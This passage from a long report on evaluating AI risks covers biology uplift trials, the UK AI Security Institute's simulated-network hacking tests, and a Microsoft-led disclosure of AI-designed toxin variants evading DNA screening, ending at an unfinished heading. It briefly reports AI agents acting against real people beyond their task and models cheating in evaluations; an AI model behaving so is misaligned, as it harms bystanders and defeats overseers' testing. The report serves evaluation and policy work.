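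The recount gives reason to expect more from newer models. If wrong advice, and not just lack of practice, caused many of the failures, a more accurate model could raise the success rate even if novices were no more skilled at lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that future studies could find more uplift for this reason. They may well be right, but 17 people failed at the bench despite having a workable plan, and only a new trial can show how many more would succeed with better advice.

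### Who gains most from AI help

If novices do badly because they cannot recognise wrong advice, people with some training should get more out of the same model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), makes this argument and suggests that someone with basic university training in biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. An expert in a neighbouring field may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while an expert in the field itself is more likely to gain speed and help with troubleshooting than a new ability.

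There is little direct evidence for this. Chan and colleagues describe CRISPR-GPT, an AI system for planning gene editing that junior researchers used to carry out successful experiments. This shows that people with some training can use AI help in a laboratory, but the study didn't compare them with novices. Hong and colleagues found no link between people's earlier experience and how much AI helped them grow cells. Their participants were too alike in experience to settle the question, since 84% scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of experience in biology.

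Novices have done much better on computer tasks. Scale Labs ran a study of computer-based biology tasks with SecureBio and two universities, and reports that novices with AI outperformed trained experts on several sets of questions. According to the Hindustan Times, the novices scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test and the experts 22%.

The latest models working alone scored 55% to 61% by the newspaper's figures, about twice what the novices achieved with AI. Differences between the models may explain some of the gap, but it also suggests that the novices failed to get the best answers from AI, or got them but did not trust them. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, AI alone and people with AI, partly to expose such losses.

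Whether novices or trained people gain more also depends on the measure. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of completing a task from 1% to 5%, and a trained biologist's from 40% to 60%. The novice's chance is five times as high and the biologist's only one and a half times, but the biologist gains 20 percentage points to the novice's 4 and is still far more likely to succeed. If someone had no chance without AI and has some chance with it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning sign in its own right. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about states with weapons programmes, where a small relative improvement could matter a great deal because these states already have so much expertise and equipment.

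Even trained scientists seem to get less help from AI with laboratory work than with work at the computer. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. Moulange has heard from doctoral students who find AI transformational when an experiment goes wrong, but he knows of no thorough, regular survey of how much it helps top scientists.

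The written tests may be partly responsible for this uncertainty. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks based on raw laboratory data. According to OpenAI, existing tests use charts and images chosen for scientific papers, so they may leave out the ambiguous pictures and conflicting observations of everyday work. A biologist would notice this gap more easily than an AI specialist, because people who have never taken a bad laboratory image tend to assume that clean journal images are good test material.

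A trial with experts would be the best way to measure how much they gain from AI, but it would be harder to run than the one with novices. The METR essay points out that expert teams are difficult to recruit, and that success is hard to define when the task is to invent something new. Such a study could also produce dangerous knowledge. The study's designers would need to know enough biology to keep it safe and realistic, and enough about AI to make sure the experts got the most out of the models.

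### Why the National Academies and RAND differ

Informed people have drawn quite different conclusions about AI and biological weapons. The US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) is fairly calm about the risk. Its committee considered whether AI could help someone design harmful molecules such as toxins, make an existing pathogen more virulent or design a new virus. The committee concluded that AI biological models had only a limited ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease and spreads. One member wrote in The Connected Ideas Project that the truth is "neither so dire nor so utopian".

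RAND is more worried about AI-enabled attacks and announced a strategy against them in August 2026 (RAND, 2026). Steph Guerra, its lead author, said in the announcement that AI was lowering "the technical, operational and motivational barriers" that had kept such attacks out of reach for most people. The strategy's nine measures include stronger safeguards on models, screening of orders for genetic material and a faster response to outbreaks.

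The two organisations disagree less than they appear to, because they were answering different questions. The US Department of Defense had asked the National Academies about AI-enabled biological tools, specialised programs for tasks such as designing proteins. RAND examined the whole path to an attack, including the help that a general chatbot could give. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) had already distinguished these risks. A chatbot might give more people access to a known danger, whereas a design tool might let a skilled group create something worse. The committee's doubts about designing a more dangerous virus are therefore compatible with RAND's concern about people making an existing one.

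Experts also disagree about which of these risks deserves more attention. At a meeting described by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026), several participants emphasised that chatbots widen access to knowledge, while others were more concerned about sophisticated groups using specialised tools. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that "AI bio is not one thing, and biorisk is not one thing."

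The date of the evidence also matters, because models improved between the Academies' report in 2025 and RAND's strategy in August 2026. RAND's own findings had changed over time. In a 2024 RAND exercise cited by Chan and colleagues, teams planned attacks with or without a language model, and the model made no statistically significant difference to how workable the plans were. In December 2025, according to the Hindustan Times, two RAND scientists showed that commercially available models could assist with the hardest stage of assembling a virus's genetic material. Correct instructions are still not evidence that a novice could follow them. The trial by Hong and colleagues tried to measure whether novices could do so.

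A lack of biological expertise does not explain the contrast, since Guerra is a molecular biologist by training and Michael Imperiale, who co-chaired the Academies' committee, is a microbiologist. They also describe the practical obstacles similarly. Imperiale told the Hindustan Times that an attacker would have to do more than put a virus's genetic material into cells and wait. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra calls getting information from a model one small step on a long pathway. She adds that the risk of the whole pathway is very hard to test, so researchers must rely on "snapshots" of parts of it.

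RAND and Imperiale differ more clearly on what to do under uncertainty. RAND argues that some safeguards will take years to build, and that waiting for undeniable proof would leave a dangerous gap. In the National Academies' *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*, Imperiale suggests weighing the risk of misuse against the need for research that protects people. Both positions are consistent with all the results from the trial and the written test.

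Expertise does affect other disagreements. Moulange says he still meets biosecurity specialists who insist that AI will never overcome the barrier of tacit knowledge and who have never heard of the Virology Capabilities Test. The test leaves out manual skill, so they might keep their view after studying it, but for now they are judging AI on old information. By contrast, the experts and forecasters surveyed before the novice trial expected too much of both the novices and the models.

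People who know the recent evidence still disagree somewhat. Chan and colleagues consider tacit knowledge a substantial barrier, but they cite an analysis arguing that others have overstated it. More trials could narrow that disagreement. The National Academies and RAND differ mostly because they set out to answer different questions, and adding AI specialists to the Academies' committee would not have changed its assignment. Someone who understood both AI and biology might have had more influence at the Department of Defense, when officials there were deciding what to ask.

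## Britain's AI Security Institute and the testing of hacking ability

Hacking ability is in one respect easier to test than biological risk, because testers can give a model a simulated company network and let it attack on its own, without recruiting novices or running a laboratory. They still need security knowledge to make the network realistic, and AI knowledge to get the model's best performance and notice when a score is misleading. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has brought together people from both fields since 2023.

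### A mixed staff inside government

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced AISI at an AI safety summit in November 2023. According to a New York Times report in The Indian Express in May 2026, it had roughly 100 employees and £360 million of government money. A few weeks later, AISI advertised for a director to help lead about 200 staff, over 100 of them technical, so the newspaper had probably counted only the technical staff. AISI puts its funding at £66 million a year, which suggests the £360 million covers several years. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026.

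The newspaper described the staff as a mix of weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers, who came from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Adam Beaumont, then the interim director, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had led the governance team at OpenAI.

AISI does not seem to require each recruit to have both kinds of expertise. Its *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team*, an open invitation to apply to the team that tests hacking ability, is for "cyber security experts and software engineers". The advertisement also says the work requires deep expertise in frontier AI, so AISI presumably expects security specialists to know something about AI already or to learn it from colleagues.

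ITPro's *There needs to be an order of magnitude more effort*, a report on a 2025 security conference, gives an example of how such colleagues help each other. Daniel Rohrer, a security executive at Nvidia, described telling data scientists about a standard security principle, that a system should keep instructions and data in separate channels. They replied that models don't work like that at all. The security staff learned from the exchange that they could not rely on a familiar protection, and the data scientists learned why its absence mattered. Rohrer said people can be useful in this work without learning how to train models.

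Pay was one obstacle to hiring. Apart from senior leaders, AISI's staff can earn up to £145,000, made up of a civil service base of £76,475 and a "technical allowance" of £68,525. Even so, many employees had turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies, according to The Indian Express, and some described their time at AISI as a "tour of duty".

The hiring rules were another obstacle, because the British civil service normally has to fill posts by fair and open competition, which can be slow. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that the people AISI wanted usually expect to start work within a week of applying. The law allows the Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, to make exceptions. It tried out "Class Approvals", which let AISI appoint a small number of people to specified kinds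 of role if they passed several technical and behavioural interviews. After monitoring these appointments, the Commission allowed AISI to make more, and has since extended the arrangement to other organisations.

In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Peter Wallich, a former AISI adviser, said that standardised interview panels and name-blind recruitment can make it harder to identify people with unusual technical skills. This fits Collins's finding that people outside a field may be unable to tell a real expert from someone who sounds like one. AISI uses technical interviews and coding tests for its technical posts, which should help.

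AISI can also hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, so it has a wider choice of candidates than US agencies that need citizens with clearances. However, the lower levels of security clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. Wallich said these rules can prevent experts from sharing what they know in classified settings. AISI may therefore hire a foreign specialist quickly but wait years before that person can see the relevant intelligence.

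It is unclear how much hiring limits AISI now. Its technical team grew from just over 30 researchers in May 2024 to more than 100 people two years later, and AISI says on its website that it needs "top talent" and is growing quickly. But in October 2026, AISI's *Current openings at AI Security Institute* listed only eight jobs. Four, including the only one in the cyber team, were invitations to express interest in possible future roles. In late November, AISI's careers page had no open technical roles. AISI may have been recruiting without advertising, or it may have had no money for more posts. Either way, the listings don't suggest that it had many vacancies it couldn't fill.

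### From puzzles to simulated networks

In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), a member of AISI's cyber team explains how its tests changed. In 2023 most testers asked models written questions and graded the answers. AISI moved quickly to "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable server to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. AISI first commissioned some puzzles, then adapted public ones.

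AISI chose this format mainly because it suited AI testing. AISI often had access to a new model for only a short time before release, and software could check whether the model had found the flag. Public puzzles came with a record of how long human competitors had taken, which AISI could compare with the models' results. But the solutions were online, so a model might do well because it had seen the answers in training.

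A puzzle with one flag gives only a pass or a fail, so AISI began recording how many stages a model completed and reading the logs of its attempts. Security specialists also gave a model hints as it worked, to see how close it was to a solution. This required enough security expertise to find a useful hint and enough experience with models to tell whether the hint had revealed an ability or just supplied the answer.

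The puzzles were also unlike real company networks. Most used only the Linux operating system, and every machine could usually reach every other. Few had monitoring software to detect an attacker. Ghanem adds that the puzzles left out much of the slow searching that a real intrusion involves, because human players would find it boring. He considers this searching very informative in tests of models.

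AISI decided to build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where testers can safely measure attacks. It had first looked at existing ranges, but many were for training people, and each of these tended to teach one weakness with little to distract the player. Others dated from the era of an earlier kind of AI. The table lists the main features AISI wanted and why.

| Feature | Reason | Source of the idea |
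|---|---|---|
| Windows and other systems as well as Linux | Company networks use them | Security practice |
| Barriers between parts of the network | Real attackers can't reach every machine at once | Security practice |
| A starting point inside the network | Attackers have many ways to get in | Security practice |
| Monitoring software | Real attackers have to avoid detection | Security practice |
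| Dead ends and slow searching | Real intrusions involve both, and models may get stuck in different places from people | Both |
| Credit for partial progress | A pass or fail hides how close a model came | AI testing |
| A large computing allowance | Models often get further when they can work for longer | AI testing |

Most of the new features came from security practice. Ghanem thinks good ranges are rare partly because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks, which he says is probably the right use of their time. He is describing a shortage of experienced security engineers, who would not need to know much about AI to build a realistic network. AISI got some of this expertise from a contractor, the American security company SpecterOps. In a statement on SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, AISI thanks the company for helping to design and build the ranges.

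AISI gave models internet access in some cyber tests because an attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that in a small number of runs, AI agents used this access to act against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI disclosed the incident in August 2026 and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It resumed most testing around the end of September, after tightening controls on internet access and starting to monitor the tests as they ran. AISI already had experts in both fields, so inadequate procedures are a more likely cause than a lack of expertise.

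### "The Last Ones"

"The Last Ones" is a range that simulates an attack on a small company network. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal protected data from an internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the attack has 32 steps, which testers group into nine milestones. The milestones show how far a model got even if it didn't finish.

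AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Such estimates are uncertain, even for AISI's shorter cyber tasks. It timed people on just over a third of those tasks and relied on experts' judgement for the rest.

AISI let each model use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Its shorter tasks allow only 2.5 million, which makes models easier to compare over time but understates what they can do. On "The Last Ones", models were still making progress as they approached the 100 million limit. A security specialist who didn't know this might stop a test too early and conclude that the model couldn't carry out the attack.

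Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete the range. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The table also includes two other AISI ranges: "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems, and "Zero Energy", a better-protected company network that AISI reported on in December.

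| Range | Model | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
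| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at "The Last Ones", a gap at least as large as 3 versus 6 successes would occur by chance about 37% of the time. The newer version's success on "Cooling Tower", which the first version never completed, makes a real improvement more likely. The figure for GPT-5.5 also changed slightly from the 2 in 10 reported earlier in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

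When the first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete the attack, it got only a little further than the next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, did on average. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps over ten attempts, or about 220 in total. Its three complete attacks account for 96 of those, which leaves about 124 for the other seven attempts, or roughly 18 each. Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

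AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. The result is much weaker evidence of how the model would perform against better-defended ones, because "The Last Ones" had no security staff or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm.

This matters a great deal in a long attack. Suppose defenders had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attacker at each of the 32 steps, and these chances were independent. An attack that would otherwise have succeeded would then get through only about 19% of the time (0.95³²). The real chance of detection could be much higher or lower, and tests on a range without defenders can't measure it.

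Ghanem had said in early 2025 that he would probably want to check the ability to avoid monitoring first. AISI's cyber team therefore knew about the gap more than a year before the Mythos Preview results, but it still had to build a range to fill it.

### A harder range

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence, helped review the network's security. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no route planted by its designers for the attacker to find. Its computers also ran software that automatically looked for signs of attack.

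AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a technical fault cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took a little over five hours. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI said that the model solved the range "the first time we used it".

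According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would manage this. Few organisations have as much experience of both AI and hacking tests as AISI, but its forecast was wrong within the year. Expertise in both fields evidently doesn't make the pace of AI progress easy to predict.

Zero Energy is stronger evidence than "The Last Ones" because the models had to find their own way through a network with real protections. But OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, and nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other limitations. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and its software lacked the latest security updates. AISI had also switched off a built-in Windows protection that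 didn't work well with its simulated machines.

A configuration error also made the test easier. AISI meant the models to start outside the protected part of the network, but the error let them reach internal systems from the beginning, though without passwords. The results therefore show what the models could do after getting in, but provide little evidence of whether they could have got in by themselves. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

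Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks. The test's limitations should therefore give little reassurance to an organisation with old software and nobody monitoring its systems.

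The results could also understate the danger. AISI thinks the models might have performed better with improved supporting software, a larger budget or a person to guide them. It did not measure how much the models help human attackers, which would require a trial with human participants, like the one Hong and colleagues ran in biology.

### Time, access and computing

AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. It could do this partly because it already had its ranges and the software to run and score the tests. It also had access to the model, which Anthropic had not released to the public. The Indian Express reports that AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States given access for safety testing. The tests may have taken longer than six days, since AISI could have begun them before the announcement.

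This speed depended on earlier work. AISI can test a new model within days if it already has a suitable range. But a new kind of danger may require a new range, and the Zero Energy range took five months to build. Hiring more experts during those six days would have made little difference.

Other testers had much worse conditions. In July 2026, some told Axios that they were getting far less time with new models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). They often had to share a single access point that limited how much each of them could use the model. The computing needed for larger tests was also becoming too expensive.

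On Zero Energy, the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15.4 hours and needed about 73 million tokens, according to Help Net Security. Twelve such runs would take nearly eight days one after another. A tester with plenty of access can run them all at once and finish within a day or so, but someone who shares a slow connection may be unable to. The computing for a median run cost $168, so twelve would have cost roughly $2,000. For AISI this is a small expense compared with five months of work on the range, though the cost rises quickly if testers compare many models and settings.

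Expertise can help testers make better use of limited access. AISI has released a tool that stops repeating a test once the result is precise enough and uses the remaining computing power where results are less certain. Knowledge of AI also helps testers recognise invalid results, which is important because AISI found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations in July 2026. But even expert testers can't examine a model that its developer hasn't made available.

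Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, told Axios that companies give testers access voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side". He thinks this explains much of the shortage of time and access. AISI has no regulatory power either, though being part of the government may make it easier to get companies to cooperate.

Some tests also need expensive materials. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a cybersecurity test, in which models would look for serious, undisclosed software flaws. Canal said that to build it responsibly, his team would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments.

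## AI-designed toxins and the screening of DNA orders

A Microsoft-led team found that the software that checks orders for synthetic DNA missed some AI-designed variants of harmful proteins. In 2023 the team tried coordinated disclosure, a practice from software security, to deal with the problem. Security researchers who find a software flaw often tell the people who can fix it before publishing, so that defenders have time to act before attackers learn of it.

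### How companies check orders

Biologists who want to study a protein often order the DNA that encodes it from a specialist company, which makes the DNA and ships it within days. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how companies like his check these orders. Software compares the sequence with a database of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

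Governments list dangerous organisms and toxins by name, not by sequence, so someone has to compile the screening database. The main US list has 63 entries, according to CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* explains that the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group, took on the job of turning such lists into sequences. This takes biological judgement, because a dangerous organism also has plenty of harmless DNA. *Beyond sequence similarity* mentions false alarms about harmless sequences as one weakness of current screening.

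Matching DNA orders against a database of known dangerous sequences worked reasonably well when anyone who wanted a dangerous protein had to copy a natural one or stay close to it. AI tools can now design new proteins, and a harmful one might not resemble anything in the database.

The industry had already dealt with a milder version of this problem, which Tessa Alexanian, technical lead at the non-profit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), described on a Microsoft Research podcast. Biologists had begun rewriting genes to work better in other organisms, which changed the DNA but left the protein much the same. Companies that had compared only DNA had to start comparing proteins too.

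All this was voluntary. As late as 2024, no country legally required companies to screen orders, according to *Developing a common global baseline for nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Wheeler, 2024).

### Finding the flaw and telling people about it

In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He asked Bruce Wittmann, a protein engineer at Microsoft, whether freely available AI tools could redesign a toxin so that screening software would miss it. Wittmann generated thousands of variants of the toxin ricin on a computer. Two large DNA makers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies (IDT), ran the variants through their screening systems, which failed to catch them.

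Horvitz and Wittmann wrote up the result but showed it only to a few trusted contacts, some of them in government. One official advised them not to distribute the paper, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025). A biosecurity lead at the White House science office called the finding the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity. The term comes from cybersecurity and means a flaw that defenders don't know about and so have had no time to fix.

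Horvitz then asked Microsoft's head of security, Charlie Bell, and his staff how they handle zero days. They pointed him to the model of a computer emergency response team, which coordinates the repair of a flaw. Microsoft reports that in the biosecurity version, DNA makers, developers of screening software and biosecurity specialists worked together confidentially.

The group had to decide whom it could safely tell about the experiment. Jacob Beal, a scientist at RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software, was among those who raised the question. The group reasoned that anyone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours already knew enough to be told.

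In about July 2024, the team told IGSC members around the world about the flaw and where to get the repaired software. A preprint made the flaw public in December 2024, and the full paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025.

### The repairs and what they missed

The companies that made the screening software wrote the patches, and Beal played a leading role. Wittmann says all the major screening systems had a first patch within one or two weeks.

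That fix worked on ricin but might not have worked on other proteins. The team therefore extended the test to 72 proteins: 62 toxins that were under export controls or raised similar concerns, and 10 viral proteins. Wittmann generated more than 70,000 variants, and the team compared how well the old and new software detected them. Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025) reports that the confidential phase of the project lasted ten months, so most of that time went on testing whether the fix worked more generally and improving it.

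The preprint by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, reports that some of the original tools could not reliably detect the variants. After the repairs, the tools caught an average of 97% of the variants that computer predictions rated more likely to work like the original protein. eWeek's *'Up to 100%' of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* reports that one tool flagged only about 23% of variants before the repairs, and that the average afterwards was 72%. This average is presumably lower because it includes the many variants that were unlikely to work.

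With an average detection rate of 97%, about 30 in every 1,000 of the more worrying variants still got through, and some tools will have done worse. Adam Clore of IDT, one of the paper's authors, called the patch "incomplete", according to Fudzilla.

Nobody knows how many of these variants would have been harmful, because the team never made any of the proteins. The microbiologist Arturo Casadevall told NPR that laboratory work would be a valuable check but that weapons treaties might prohibit it (WBHM, *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*). Wittmann and others later ran a laboratory study with harmless proteins instead, which suggested that the design tools they tested may not be good enough to make proteins that both work and escape the repaired software. This is reassuring if harmless proteins are a fair stand-in for toxins.

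*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) reports the team's retest of the software, using a harder test based on the same variants. Two of the four repaired tools did well without further changes. Of the others, one missed too many harmful sequences and one raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better. Because the variants came from the original project, the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle variants made with newer design tools. For this reason, Diggans, the head of biosecurity at Twist, would like someone to repeat the original study every six months.

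A more lasting solution would be software that predicts what a protein does, regardless of what it resembles. Wittmann and colleagues write that early work has begun but that no such software is ready for use. Regulators may want it sooner than developers can supply it. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reported that a US standard was due to shift from resemblance to function on 13 October 2026, and that eleven days before that date the government had not issued the promised guidance.

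### Deciding what to publish

Wittmann says the team wrote its first paper within a month and expanded it within two more, then spent one and a half to two years working out what to publish. Some experts told the team that a possible catastrophe was reason enough never to share such results, while others said that nobody could build defences without them.

*Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for other researchers to reproduce the work, according to The Tech. Reviewers asked for some of the details that the team had deliberately left out. A study is normally published with enough detail for others to repeat it, but in this case the details could also have helped people who wanted to make toxins.

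The team responded by publishing the paper with more detail than the preprint and letting IBBIS control access to the rest. It sorted the sensitive material into three tiers: the variants themselves, the variants together with a record of which ones the software had caught, and the computer code. Researchers who want access give their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a confidentiality duty. IBBIS tells rejected applicants why, so they can challenge the decision.

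Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system indefinitely. The rules also allow for releasing material once it is no longer dangerous, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Horvitz believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally accepted tiered access as a way to manage hazardous information.

Most of the delay came from the lack of an accepted procedure. The team already had people who understood the proteins, the software and the risks, and adding more might have produced more conflicting advice. Wittmann hopes other teams can now follow this example and decide much faster.

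### Who knew what

The project needed several kinds of knowledge, and different people supplied them.

| Step | Main knowledge needed | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the variants | AI protein design | Wittmann |
| Choosing the 72 proteins | Toxins, viruses and export controls | Diggans and Beal |
| Repairing the software | Screening methods | Beal and other software makers |
| Planning whom to tell, and when | Security disclosure | Horvitz, advised by Microsoft's security staff |
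| Controlling access to the data | Biosecurity and checks on customers | Alexanian and IBBIS |

Several of these people had expertise in both domains long before the project. Wittmann began in organic chemistry and synthetic biology, and turned to AI to find an easier way to re-engineer the chemistry of cells. Diggans studied computer science and microbiology because he couldn't choose between them, then took a doctorate in computational biology and worked on biodefence for five years. Alexanian trained as an engineer and found she preferred automating laboratories to looking after microbes.

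Their combined knowledge probably mattered most at the beginning. A screening specialist might not have known how good the design tools had become, and a protein designer would have had little reason to think about screening. Once Horvitz asked the question, Wittmann could generate the variants and give them to people who knew how their own screening software worked.

Knowledge of security disclosure was easier to obtain. Horvitz consulted Microsoft's security specialists, so none of the biologists had to become security experts. Few biosecurity groups can consult a large software company's security department, but the basics of disclosure are public and take much less time to learn than protein design. The group also met regularly for months, which gave its members time to develop a working language like the one Galison found among radar scientists.

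Alexanian gives some evidence that interest in biosecurity is scarcer than skill. She and Diggans receive alerts about dozens of new papers on AI and biology every week, but they see a paper that applies AI methods to biosecurity only once or twice a year. Many people evidently have most of the necessary skills but use them for other work.

### Where the comparison with software fails

The first fix took no longer than a software repair would, because software does the screening and its makers could change the code as soon as they understood the problem. But the flaw was harder to define than the particular hole that a typical software patch closes. Diggans points out that the same method could disguise almost any protein that the industry worries about, so a new tool had no fixed set of threats to detect. The repairs made detection much better but did not fully solve the problem.

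The repaired software also has to reach every company. Horvitz imagined screening tools that update themselves in the background, as Windows does. That would help only companies that already screen their orders, and a customer whom one company refuses can try another. The IGSC has just over 40 members in 10 countries. About 34% of the world's DNA providers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*.

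IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* estimates that roughly 80% of commercial providers would have to screen their orders to meaningfully reduce the risk. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) aim to exceed that level by 2030 and to have 90% of providers recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Good software does not guarantee that providers will screen well. In a test described in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, most of the providers tested, including most of the IGSC members, sent material they should have questioned to an organisation that didn't exist.

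No one can patch DNA that a company has already shipped. With good records, a company could run old orders through its new screening software and find a suspicious customer, but it could not undo the delivery. Record-keeping is therefore more important than it would be if companies could recall the DNA. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to require both screening and records, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*.

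Attackers are also much rarer. Diggans told NPR that Twist had referred orders to law enforcement fewer than five times in ten years, and that the number of people really trying to misuse DNA "may be very close to zero". Ten months of secrecy was therefore less risky than it would be for a popular computer program, which criminals probe constantly. Defenders also have few real attempts to learn from. The low number of referrals could mean that hardly anyone tries, but it doesn't rule out that screening missed someone.

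### The US rules of November 2026

In 2024, the US government issued a framework that would have required federally funded researchers to buy DNA from companies that screened their orders. The Trump administration withdrew it in 2025 and promised a stronger replacement.

The replacement came on 5 November 2026. Wang (2026) describes it in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese newspaper's account of a report in *Science*. Federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA from officially approved suppliers. The same applies to benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA. Suppliers must verify their customers' identity and screen orders for potentially dangerous sequences. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days, so they should apply in full by mid-October 2027.

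They address part of the adoption problem, because a company that wants to sell to federally funded laboratories will now have to screen. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also welcomes the policy, but says that some of its key terms are vague and leave room for evasion. He hopes companies will screen all their customers, including those the policy doesn't cover.

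The new U.S. DNA screening policy does not cover privately funded buyers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could close this gap by passing the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026, a bipartisan bill that would require DNA providers to screen both orders and customers. Gammack, who supports the bill, argues that under a voluntary system, companies that skip the checks can win business from those that pay for them.

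Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy covers only new benchtop machines and merely encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones. She adds that it applies only in the United States, and that people can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it. Before the policy came out, Hopkins (2026) was more hopeful in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* about the reach of US requirements in general, since foreign companies may adopt screening to keep access to the American market.

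NIST is responsible for making the system work, but Wang reports that the government has not given it enough money. Endy says the agency has a lot to do in a short time and can't be sure of getting the funds. Esvelt expects the policy to create a huge amount of extra work for biosafety officers at universities and other institutions. Most of that work will be checking suppliers and purchases, which takes time and clear instructions more than knowledge of AI.

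## The dispute over access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models

In June 2026, US officials took little more than a day to act on a flaw in the safeguards of a new AI model. They had to judge what the model could do and how much that would help a hacker. Their decision led Anthropic to take its two newest models offline for most of the month. By contrast, the team that found the flaw in DNA screening kept it confidential for months while software makers worked on repairs.

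### From Project Glasswing to the June releases

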